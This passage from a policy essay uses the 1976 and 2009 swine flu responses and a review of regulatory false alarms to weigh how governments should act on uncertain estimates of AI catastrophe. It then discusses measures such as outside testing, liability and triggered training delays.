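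Sencer and some colleagues feared that a stockpile would reach people too late. In 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had been given before large outbreaks began. State officials who had doubted the programme later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. That seems optimistic, because at 1976's pace of 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating 200 million would have taken 44 weeks, although people would have been much keener to get vaccinated in a real epidemic. Waiting for a trigger would have reduced protection somewhat if the virus had returned, but it would have spared 45 million people an injection they turned out not to need.

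Sencer and Millar defend the programme, arguing that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. But they also write that the decision to start vaccinating solely because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate.

### The criticism of the response in 2009

In 2009 a different swine flu virus did cause a pandemic, but it killed far fewer people than many had feared. Rodgers and Mundasad (2010), in *Billions wasted on swine flu pandemic that never came*, said WHO had predicted 7.5 million deaths. CIDRAP's *Fineberg* gives later estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths, so 7.5 million was about 19 times the highest of these. A relatively mild ordinary flu season kills about as many people, but the 2009 virus killed more children and young adults, so its victims lost more years of life.

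Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme, chaired an outside review of WHO's response. In their draft findings, the reviewers rejected the charge that WHO had overstated the threat, CIDRAP News reported in *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011). According to KFF's summary of the press coverage, they found "crucial mistakes" but no evidence that WHO had exaggerated the danger to help vaccine companies.

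Much of the spending was defensible even though the worst forecasts were wrong, because governments had to order vaccine before they had good estimates of the severity.

### How often precautions prove unnecessary

These two cases cannot show how common unnecessary precautions are. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out in a review for a European Environment Agency report on early warnings. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the supposed risk and scientists could later say with at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. Four of the 88 cases qualified.

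| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 |
| Governments never regulated it | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the 1976 vaccinations, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists learned only later that it does not do so in people. Hansen and Tickner argue that officials could hardly have known that saccharin or the 1976 virus would prove harmless. They conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

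The share of false alarms depends on how one treats the other categories. The four false alarms make up less than 5% of all 88 cases, but one in eight of the 32 that the review classed as either real risks or false alarms. If all the uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 in 88, or 41%. The 11 alarms that never led to government regulation include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim was certainly too high as an estimate of risk, even though it did not lead to a mistaken regulation.

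Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review sometimes called a risk real when nobody had shown actual or potential harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. By such criteria a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms.

The way the cases were selected is an even greater obstacle to estimating a general rate. Most came from a few books and articles that criticised regulation, and nobody drew them at random from all the precautions governments have taken. An unnecessary rule that no critic wrote about could not appear on the list. The review shows that many of the critics' examples were poor, but it does not establish that governments more often do too little. The agency's earlier volume contained only cases of ignored warnings. Neither collection gives a probability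 that a new warning about AI will prove false.

### Whether governments should use such probabilities

For the most extreme dangers, it is disputed whether estimates are reliable enough to guide policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters usually estimate a risk from similar past events, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. They can sometimes use a theory instead, as scientists do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement.

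Forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's record on other questions is not enough to tell whether their estimate of a rare danger is far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the exact probability of every event. Another gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. The first forecaster would need about 100 million or a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring method, to be 95% sure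 of scoring better. Yet for a one-in-a-million danger, the second forecaster's estimate would be 10,000 times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI could be catastrophic are more likely to study or forecast it. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but hardly penalises anyone for overestimating a rare event. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these aside. They think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

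A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably make it worse. The formula for the threshold supports this objection, because a government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the risk were below *C*/(*s* × *L*), whether or not it names a figure. But the reply gives no reason to believe the risk is high. Someone still has to decide what governments should do when the evidence is inconclusive, and Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof is a political answer to that question rather than a finding about AI.

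Another reader pointed out that many estimates do not specify what precautions they assume. The chance that an asteroid destroys civilisation is lower if people would try to deflect it, but a government deciding whether to build a deflection system needs to know the risk both with and without one. Amodei makes the related point in the November essay that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do.

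Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to give probabilities because experts who give different numbers have to explain why, and their explanations show the decision-maker which assumptions matter. That reason still holds despite much of this criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. They also accept forecasts of measurable milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because people can check those. Their argument against using estimates is therefore much weaker for hacking or fraud, where researchers can count at least some of the harm, than for extinction.

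### Precautions that do not depend on the exact figure

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The first reader added that policies should also help if the risk is high. A precaution meets both conditions if it is effective and its threshold, the risk above which it is worth its cost, is below the lowest estimate anyone in the dispute defends. Suppose a reporting rule costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster that would otherwise happen. The threshold is 0.1%, so people who put the risk at 0.2% and at 5% can both support the rule. For someone who puts it at one in a million, the rule would be worth its cost only if it had other benefits, such as exposing ordinary security faults.

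Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators are good candidates for general support. Lifland supports all three despite wanting a pause. These measures would also help find security flaws and common kinds of misuse, so they would be useful even if AI poses no risk of extinction. Compulsory waiting periods and powers to block training are much less likely to win general support, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development.

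Legal liability requires no advance estimate, since companies pay for harm after it happens. Amodei wants them to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed all the AI safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but both think liability alone is not enough. One problem is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

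Governments could also prepare strong measures without using them yet, as Neustadt and Fineberg recommended for the vaccine. They could pass a law letting them delay training, and specify in advance which test results would start or end a delay. People who consider the danger remote would give up little unless those results appeared. The law would work only if officials learned of the results in time. Companies run many of the tests on their own unreleased models, so officials would need evaluators inside the companies or a legal duty to report.
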